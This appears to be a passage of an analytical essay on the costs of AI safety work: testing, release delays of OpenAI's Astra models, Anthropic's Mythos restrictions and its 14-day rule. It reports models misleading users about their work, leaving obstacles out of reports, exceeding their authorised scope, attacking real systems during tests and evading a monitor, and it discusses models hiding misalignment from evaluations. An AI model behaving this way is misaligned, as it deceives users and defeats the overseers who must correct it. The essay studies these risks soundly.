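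Anthropic rated each of the four grounds as making hidden misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Combining them works best if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that was good at hiding its motives could undermine several at once, because Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models also comes partly from tests.

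The best guess in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

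METR describes this review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

METR had raised a similar objection before. In its review of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning the chance that the assessment would detect misalignment if it were there. Let m be the probability of misalignment before the assessment and v its sensitivity. After a clean result, and assuming no false alarms, the probability becomes

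m(1 − v) / (m(1 − v) + 1 − m)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned. A clean result lowers that chance to about 5 percent if the assessment catches 50 percent of misaligned models, and to about 0.1 percent if it catches 99 percent. Repeating the same assessment adds little, because a misaligned model that evaded it once would probably evade it again. To make progress, the developer would have to find out what share of misaligned models the assessment catches, for instance by training some to be misaligned on purpose and testing them. But failures planted by researchers may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

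More time and better access do not always settle a disputed claim. For a second review, published in November, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff about whether Anthropic's AI was dramatically speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic has a warning threshold for this, which 80,000 Hours describes as two years of progress in one. METR's best estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled by October, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

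### Getting more evidence from each test

Tests built from real use, such as OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, contain fewer artificial details for a model to notice. If a test of that size found no failures of a given kind, it would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 18,000, provided the model could not tell the test from real work. It would still provide little evidence about situations that ordinary work seldom creates, such as an opportunity to disable the company's monitoring permanently. Developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity of that kind, so they have to simulate one, and the model may notice that it is simulated.

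Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Anthropic's exercises that were accidentally connected to the internet were extremely realistic, and they harmed real organisations. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Ryan reports that by November it had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and had begun monitoring others as they ran. Testing capable models safely now requires much of the security that a developer would need for using them, and outside testing companies have to provide it too.

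Interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity, could help with evaluation awareness. If researchers could tell from that activity whether a model had recognised a test, they could estimate r, discard the recognised tests and apply the rule of three to the rest. Current methods cannot do this reliably. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 only weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less certain than its written statements implied.

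Automation has far more clearly reduced the labour of checking results. In the search of 481 million transcripts, a first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent them to Claude for review. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read them, or more than 750 years of full-time work. But the earlier automated search had missed an incident. One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

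AI systems are less useful for deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to test matters because the incidents became easy to reproduce only once someone knew what kind of exercise to build. Automated searches can still find a failure nobody had thought of if they try enough situations, but so far checking has been the easiest part of testing to automate.

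Developers can also test throughout development instead of relying on a final check, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. This shortens the wait before release but doesn't reduce the total effort. METR (2026) considers periodic outside assessments of a whole company much more promising than a separate assessment of each model at its public release. One assessment could then cover several models, including those the company uses only internally.

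### How testing time changes with difficulty

In the easy scenario, testing takes a roughly fixed amount of time. Developers know which failures to look for and can see them when they occur, so the rule of three gives a definite number of tests for each target. Developers can finish a few thousand automated runs in days. Longer tasks and stricter targets increase testing time, but they would do so in any scenario.

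The middle scenario is much more expensive, and how much more depends on what testers can learn about their own tests. If they could show that a model recognised 90 percent of its tests, they would need ten times as many. A large company could probably afford that, so testing would be a gradual cost. If testers cannot measure r or the sensitivity of their assessments, more tests of the same kind do not bring them closer to the target, and the cost is steep until researchers develop better methods. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic is closer to being unable to measure these, at least for misalignment that a model might hide.

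In the hard scenario, no amount of testing can show that a capable model is safe, although a single serious failure is enough to show that a model is unsafe.

Developers have avoided most of this testing largely because their models have had limited capabilities. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophe is safe in that respect however hard alignment is, and a developer can argue this without knowing the model's motives. This was METR's main reason for accepting Anthropic's rating in October. Models' time horizons are doubling every few months, so the argument may not hold for much longer. A developer would then have to show that the model is aligned or that its safeguards would hold if it were not.

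## Release delay: OpenAI's Astra models

A developer can hold a finished model back from customers until it can show that the model is safe. OpenAI did this twice in 2026 with Astra, its most capable line of models. A dangerous ability caused the first delay and the model's misbehaviour caused the second, so only the second depended entirely on alignment.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a model it was preparing for release. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts dangerous abilities into levels and sets the safeguards for each. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new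 kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only the level below critical.

OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and expanded its tests of the safeguards. It also told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The company had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't calculate the exact delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes holding back parts of the model's development and release over "several weeks".

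By then, more tests had confirmed the critical rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether models can build attacks from known software flaws. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better than Sol on these too, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

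GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security defenders, got it first, and other paying customers got it over the next few days. Sam Altman apologised to those customers for the wait, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI had been using the model internally for weeks. A release delay therefore costs a company sales, but the company may still be able to use the model itself.

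OpenAI ended the delay when it judged its safeguards sufficient. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Another test used the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that had led to the July break-in at Hugging Face, and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

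Other evidence was less reassuring. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute published tests on 28 September in which GPT-6 Astra strayed from safety rules more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. Someone applying a stricter standard might have held the model back for longer.

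### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It cancelled the launch in late September after its researchers saw worrying behaviour in internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the new model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without asking, and used outside tools when that could be risky.

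These faults were closely related to the improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and having it persist "even when it hits friction", according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A model that looks for a way around every obstacle will finish more jobs, but it will also look for ways around security rules.

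OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 50 days after news of the cancellation. Customers got their upgrade 17 to 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to launch. The company hoped to reuse the cancelled model's pretrained base in later versions, which would save the most expensive part of the work. It could also sell a smaller model in the same series during the delay. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, reports that this model came out on 29 September and nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the cost.

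The replacement did not clearly solve the honesty problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI released it anyway, so a developer may end a delay without fixing everything that caused it.

### Which part of the delay was due to alignment

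GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed because it overstepped its authority and gave false accounts of its work. If alignment were easy, a known training method would have corrected both faults before anyone set a launch date.

GPT-6 Astra would have been late even if it did exactly what its users wanted, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous when its user is a criminal. But OpenAI also required protection against the model taking unauthorised actions of its own, and that work depends on alignment.

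| Work done before GPT-6 Astra's release | Would it be needed if alignment were easy? |
|---|---|
| Measuring the model's hacking ability | Yes |
| Protecting its weights from theft | Yes |
| Detecting and blocking criminal users | Yes |
| Training it to refuse harmful requests despite jailbreaks | Yes, but it would take less effort |
| Training it to stay within its authorised scope | Very little |
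| Monitoring it for unauthorised actions | Very little |

Sources weigh the causes of the delay differently. The Free Press Journal attributes it to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI named both the break-in and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for slowing down. It had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks because of the break-in. OpenAI has not published how long each piece of work took.

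Even with those figures, adding them up would be misleading, because different teams can work at the same time. If protection against criminals takes a weeks and alignment work takes b weeks, and the two run in parallel, the delay is

max(a, b)

Suppose a is four weeks and b is three. The delay is four weeks, and would be even if alignment were so easy that b fell to zero. If alignment were harder and b rose to twelve, the delay would be twelve weeks. The dangerous ability sets a minimum delay that doesn't depend on alignment difficulty, so harder alignment lengthens the delay only once b exceeds a.

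OpenAI also shortened the delay by accepting a different kind of alignment tax. It launched GPT-6 Astra with safeguards that it expected to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that false alarms could slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Tuning the safeguards first would have reduced these interruptions but delayed the release.

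### Delays that shrank with practice

OpenAI's alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3. Later work took about three, because the company could reuse its data and code. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists the steps between the pretrained model and an aligned one. Staff collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, gathered human comparisons of its answers, trained a reward model on those comparisons, ran reinforcement learning, and had people evaluate the result. Most steps could start only after the previous one finished, and needed several attempts.

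Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a much shorter delay of about a week for testing. The comparison is loose because it involves a different company and only the last stage of the work. Still, the delay fits the same pattern, in which familiar steps add little time.

Reusing existing safeguards probably helped with GPT-6 Astra too. OpenAI had been strengthening its defences against criminal hackers with each launch since February 2026, and for Astra it added to a system that already combined trained refusals with automatic classifiers. Building that system from scratch would presumably have taken far longer than several weeks.

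### Lost customers and rivals

Each day of delay costs a developer the money that customers would have paid to use the model, as Leike pointed out. Some customers may also move to a competitor and stay there, especially businesses that use a model through an API (a connection between their software and the developer's), because they can switch easily. Anthropic has also warned, in a policy quoted by Axios, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without strong ones.

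OpenAI's competitors moved ahead during the autumn. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 57 |

Until GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI's best public model trailed Anthropic's by about eight points and Google's by about three. GPT-6.2 Astra put OpenAI back ahead of Google and cut the gap with Anthropic to three points. OpenAI has not published a score for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is unclear how much of the gap an October launch would have closed. The delay doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when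 GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

### Whether delays let China catch up

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that if American companies held their models back, Chinese companies would probably slow down too rather than overtake them, because much of their speed comes from following American companies.

ChinaTalk starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. To estimate the gap without any help from American progress, it uses work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. The institute estimates that distillation, in which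 a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit is somewhat larger, because followers can also copy proven techniques and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. It calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. Overall, it estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

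If American companies then kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. To see how far this argument extends, suppose Chinese models always trail the newest released American model by seven months, but never fall more than 13.5 months behind the newest American model, released or not, because their developers could get that far on their own.

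| Extra delay before American releases | Months behind the newest American model, released or not | Months behind the newest released model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 1 month | 8 | 7 |
| 6 months | 13 | 7 |
| 12 months | 13.5 | 1.5 |

On these assumptions, a delay of up to about six months doesn't reduce American companies' lead in the market, and it increases their lead in the laboratory. After that, more delay barely slows followers further, so each additional month shortens the market lead by a month. Delays as short as Astra's are well within the range that leaves the market lead intact.

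The estimates behind this calculation are uncertain. The figure for distillation relies on little evidence, such as experiments by DeepSeek. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk suspects that this understates the American lead by about two months, since American companies often use their best models internally first. A release delay also does not stop followers from learning from stolen secrets and published research.

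Better defences against copying would also change the result. Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures last, Chinese companies will fall further behind whatever the release schedule, and an American delay will slow them less because they will already be copying less.

ChinaTalk's argument is about American companies delaying together. If OpenAI waits alone, its customers can switch to Claude or Gemini, and Chinese companies can learn from those models instead. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and they overtook it within weeks. A single company therefore has good reason to fear a long delay, even if the United States as a whole could withstand one.

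### What would make the delays longer

Harder alignment could lengthen a release delay by making models fail their safety checks more often. Suppose each round of retraining and testing takes seven weeks, roughly the time between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of its replacement. If each new version independently passes with probability p, the expected delay is 7/p weeks.

| Chance that a version passes | Expected delay |
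|---|---|
| 90% | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 14 weeks |
| 10% | 70 weeks |
| 0% | No end |

Slower tests make every round longer. If testing takes three of the seven weeks and testing time doubles, each round takes ten weeks. With a 50 percent chance of passing each round, the expected delay is then 20 weeks.

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent while developers know roughly how to fix each fault. If their method cannot produce the behaviour they want, every version will fail for the same reason, and the delay will last until someone finds a new method. In that case, experience would save little time, as Leike warned.

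Release delay therefore grows gradually as long as developers can fix the faults they find, and steeply when they cannot. But harder alignment would not always delay a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff could compare the model's reports with its actions. A model that hid its misconduct well enough to pass the same checks would have gone on sale in October.

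## Restricted abilities: Claude Mythos and the 14-day rule

A developer can limit who uses a finished model or what it does, instead of withholding it from everyone. Anthropic has limited access to its Claude Mythos models since April 2026. In November it also announced a trial rule that keeps new frontier models out of some of its own research for their first 14 days.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Criminals could use the same skill to break into computers, so on 7 April Anthropic gave the model only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build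 or maintain critical software. It later added about 150 more. Other customers had to use weaker Claude models.

In June Anthropic released the next version in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the approved organisations. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its first users without the restrictions on hacking.

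| Date in 2026 | Approved organisations | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | No model of this class |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1, for work in areas such as security and life sciences | Fable 5.1 |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access | No change |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |

US export controls also forced Anthropic to withdraw both June models for a time, but that was the government's decision. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic announced at the end of November that it had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

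### What customers lost

For the first nine weeks, most customers got none of the improvement that Mythos Preview offered. Anthropic lost sales and part of its lead over competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

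The loss became much smaller once Fable was available. Anthropic found that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable worked as well as Mythos. If Opus is worth 80 percent as much as Fable to a customer, and a fallback affects the whole session, the average loss is at most 0.05 × 20 = 1 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the latest versions also score similarly on a test of scientific research, with 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos.

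An average doesn't show how much the loss varied among users. Fable 5 sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus, so a biologist could have lost nearly the full 20 percent in this example while a lawyer lost nothing. Security researchers lost even more, because when Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests outright, they kept Fable from making any progress on the company's hacking tests. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for attacks, although it promised not to train models on the data.

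Many of the flagged requests were probably harmless. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too cautious so that it could release Fable sooner. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and the classifiers flagged it along with 49 others, 98 percent of the flagged sessions would be innocent. Making the classifiers less cautious would flag fewer harmless requests but make attacks easier. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

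In 2022 the strict safeguards on DALL·E 2 also interfered with some legitimate uses, according to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Comparisons of InstructGPT with GPT-3 leave out this kind of loss, so they may understate the tax. Falling back to a weaker model reduces the loss from such mistakes. Under the same assumptions as before, refusing outright in 5 percent of sessions would lose 5 percent of the product's value, instead of the 1 percent lost by falling back.

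Very little of this loss came from doubts about the model's own motives. Anthropic's automated tests had found little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, about as much as in Opus 4.8, though Anthropic published that result before it discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. Limiting Mythos to vetted organisations helps protect against criminals, but does much less to protect against a model with bad motives. Most of the restriction would therefore be necessary even if alignment were easy, as with OpenAI's limited first release of Astra.

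### What the 14-day rule covers

The 14-day rule depends much more on alignment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei announced the rule on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next training run. Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

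Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the model can still do research on security, alignment and safety during that time, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let a government agency extend the period substantially.

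The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development so much that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how much damage more capable misaligned models might do. If alignment were easy, there would be much less reason to keep a new model away from work on its successor.

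### How much time the rule costs

A 14-day wait is less than 4 percent of a year, but it starts again with every frontier model. If a company takes four months, or 120 days, to produce each generation, the wait covers 12 percent of the time available for building the next model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cover half to three quarters. The restriction also applies to work where a new model can be especially valuable to its developer. According to Scientific American, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems by the time the company described its progress towards recursive self-improvement.

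The actual delay is shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days delays the next generation by

w × (1 − 1/g)

If g is 2, for example, researchers do seven days' worth of work during a 14-day wait, and lose the other seven.

| Speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
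|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 times | 1.5 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The first row is a rough guess at the present gap. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two recent estimates of how fast Anthropic's models are improving compared with the company's earlier pace. The estimate published with Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. METR's estimate, which added data from unreleased models, was 1.9 times, or about 1.12 times the first. Both figures describe the company's overall progress, so they are only a proxy for the difference between one model and the next.

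On these numbers, the rule currently sets Anthropic back a day or two per generation. The delay may be shorter, since Anthropic has to clear a model for internal use anyway. If clearance takes five days, the rule adds nine days of waiting.

The alignment tax from a 14-day wait would rise if models took over more of the research. The gap between old and new models could widen, and generations could become shorter. If a generation took two months, 14 days would be almost a quarter of it. At that pace, a company with a 90-day wait would never use its newest model for capabilities research, because the next one would be ready before the wait ended.

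For Amodei, the rule's purpose is to slow development, so a rule that burdens Anthropic very little also gains almost no time. Häggström, a critic of Anthropic's approach, calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, the rule would add 6 × 14 = 84 days, generously assuming no progress during the waits. If the old model stays in use and g is 1.12, the rule would add only about nine days. The calculation leaves out the two-week head start that the rule gives safety researchers with each new model.

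Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt longer waits whatever its competitors do, since a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei wants the law to bind everyone. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If g were 2, a company that waited 60 days per generation would be delayed by 90 days over three generations and could lose its lead to competitors that did not wait.

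Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic keeps the rule. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Safety research is hard to separate from other work because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. Amodei's remedy is to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

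### From one subject to all use

The Mythos limits and the 14-day rule are part of a wider range of restrictions, ordered here by roughly how much a developer would lose if each were permanent.

| What the developer restricts | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous subject | Fable's limits on hacking | A small share of requests |
| Some users | Mythos for vetted organisations only | Most of the market |
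| Independent action | A person must approve every step with real consequences | Long tasks that run unattended |
| Work on AI itself | A permanent version of the 14-day rule | Faster progress on the next model |
| All use | A ban on the model | Everything |

Anthropic limited which subjects Fable could address and who could use Mythos, mainly because it distrusted some of the people who might use the models. Distrust of the model itself would justify the same restrictions for different reasons, and eventually the stronger ones too.

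A developer who knows that a model behaves badly in one area can block only that area. If the developer suspects other faults but can't tell where they are, it can limit access to expert users who are likely to notice bad work and can contain the damage. But experts can't intervene in time if the model acts on its own for hours, so a developer who fears that the model will pursue its own goals would make it ask permission before it sends a message, runs a program or spends money.

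Approval works only if the person giving it can recognise a harmful action, and sabotaged research is hard to recognise. A hidden flaw in a new training method might then affect every later model, which is a reason to keep the model out of AI research even under supervision. If the developer doubted the model's motives too much to trust even its advice, the only restriction left would be to stop using it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders already want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

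A developer need not adopt these restrictions in order. Anthropic restricted work on AI itself while still letting customers run Fable on long tasks without supervision. Its choice makes sense if the possible harm matters as much as the level of trust. Allowing a use is worthwhile only if

b > p × h

where b is the benefit, p is the probability that the model will abuse the opportunity, and h is the harm if it does. Suppose a use is worth $1 million and abuse would do $1 billion of damage. The developer should allow it only if p is below 1 in 1,000. A coding task worth the same amount, where abuse would cost $10 million, would be acceptable at any p below 1 in 10.

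Nobody knows p, so a cautious developer has to assume the highest value it hasn't ruled out. By the rule of three, ruling out a p above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean tests. In the easy scenario, the developer can run those tests and lift the restriction. In the middle scenario, it may have to restrict more uses, and for longer, while researchers improve the tests. In the hard scenario, it can't rule out even a high p, so it has to give up every use where abuse could be catastrophic, even if the model is well aligned, because it can't show that p is low.

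### How much value supervision keeps

Restrictions would sacrifice little if narrow or closely supervised systems kept most of the value of AI. Fable's narrow limits reduced its average usefulness very little, which supports this for narrow systems. METR's study of Anthropic supports it for supervised ones. METR estimated that the pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. With AI's contribution alone, the pace would be about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the earlier one. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part. A developer could therefore lose much of its models' independence and still work considerably faster than without them.

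The figure is uncertain, partly because it comes from tests with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If it does, a ban on independent action will mean giving up more useful work.

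The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5, working without supervision, took one day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line program, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If people had to review the result, and the review took a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, the job would take about a week. That is about seven times as long as the model took alone, but still more than eight times faster than doing the work by hand.

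Supervising a model that might be deceptive would take more effort than the supervision Anthropic's researchers do now. They mostly trust their models, so they can look for honest mistakes in the likely places. To catch sabotage, they would have to suspect everything. Scientific American reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. If their hours have not changed, they spend on average an eighth as long on each line, including review. If a safe review took a quarter of the time that writing the code used to take, they could ship at most four times as much as before.

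A supervised model is most useful where its work can be checked quickly and reliably. A mathematician can use a proof from a model with unknown motives if a separate program verifies every step. Alignment research seldom has such a check, because people may not be able to tell whether a new training method has made a model honest or only better at appearing honest. Anthropic's 14-day rule lets new models do this research immediately, which makes sense only while the company trusts them with it. A developer that did not trust its newest model would have to rely on people and older models, and would probably take longer to find a method that works.

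## Research time: how long it takes to find a method that works

If no known training method can align a model, somebody has to find a new one. The search could take months or decades, and nobody can schedule when it will end.

### Yudkowsky's minimum

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a lower limit on the extra time alignment takes. He compared two projects with similar computing resources and equal knowledge of how to build powerful AI. The careful project hurries where it can but keeps its chance of producing an aligned AI above 25 percent. The careless project cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He claimed that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50 percent more serial time, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is the time from start to finish, however many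 people are working.

If the careless project takes T years, the minimum delay is the smaller of T/2 and 2.

| Careless project | Half as much again would add | Minimum delay | Careful project takes at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 6 years | 3 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years |

Yudkowsky argued that even a property that is easy in theory can add 50 percent to a schedule when new software must have it the first time it runs, in conditions that nobody can fully test beforehand. The careful project has to build extra monitoring components, test for longer, wait for more approvals and give up some quick solutions. A developer would therefore face at least roughly this delay in almost any scenario, even if alignment is not especially hard, and harder alignment would add to it.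 Yudkowsky expected that at least one important idea in any safety plan would take several times the planned work, or depend on solving a deep problem in AI.

### Whether the comparisons carry over to AI

Yudkowsky supported the claim with examples from other fields. Engineers check a space probe with unusual care because they can't correct it after launch. For some projects, NASA has produced almost bug-free software through several rounds of review, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. OpenBSD's developers kept their operating system small so that they could approve every part of it. Even so, it contained one of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

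The NASA figure measures cost, which can rise much faster than time. If many reviewers check different parts of a program at once, each line becomes more expensive, but the project may finish only a little later. NASA's reviewers could also compare the code with a description of what it was supposed to do. A neural network's behaviour isn't set out in readable code, and nobody has written a complete description of good behaviour to compare it with. NASA's experience supports the view that reliability is expensive, but it is little help in estimating how long alignment would take.

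The comparison with a space probe is weaker when developers can replace a faulty model. Leike, quoted in Transformer, thinks AI companies can improve their safeguards step by step as they release a series of models. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that they have room to fail many times, because new models need so much capital and improve so gradually that no single one will give its owner a decisive advantage. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after finding its faults and released a replacement within two months, which is impossible with a probe that has left Earth. But a model that hid its faults until it could resist correction would be much more like the probe. Yudkowsky still fears that developers will run out of time for trial and error.

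Yudkowsky notes that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. But even a careless builder needs a rocket that doesn't explode, so that builder also has to pay for much of the safety work. Similarly, AI companies would do some safety training for commercial reasons anyway, which narrows the gap between a careful project and a careless one.

Current delays are not a test of Yudkowsky's claim, because today's companies are less careful than the project he had in mind. They have adopted some of the precautions he listed, such as using one AI to look for problems in another. But he also expected the project to avoid enormous neural networks wherever people needed to understand the system, and today's models are enormous neural networks throughout.

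### Difficulty as a ratio of years

A proposal from 2023 uses time as the measure of difficulty itself. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can, and defines the alignment tax as

years to build aligned AGI, if nobody builds it until they are more than 95 percent confident that it is safe ÷ years to build AGI on the present course

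The proposal then assigns a ratio to several groups. The ratios are based on one person's reading of each group's views, and the last column is only an illustration.

| Group | Ratio | Time to aligned AGI, if AGI is 10 years away on the present course |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem | About 1 | About 10 years |
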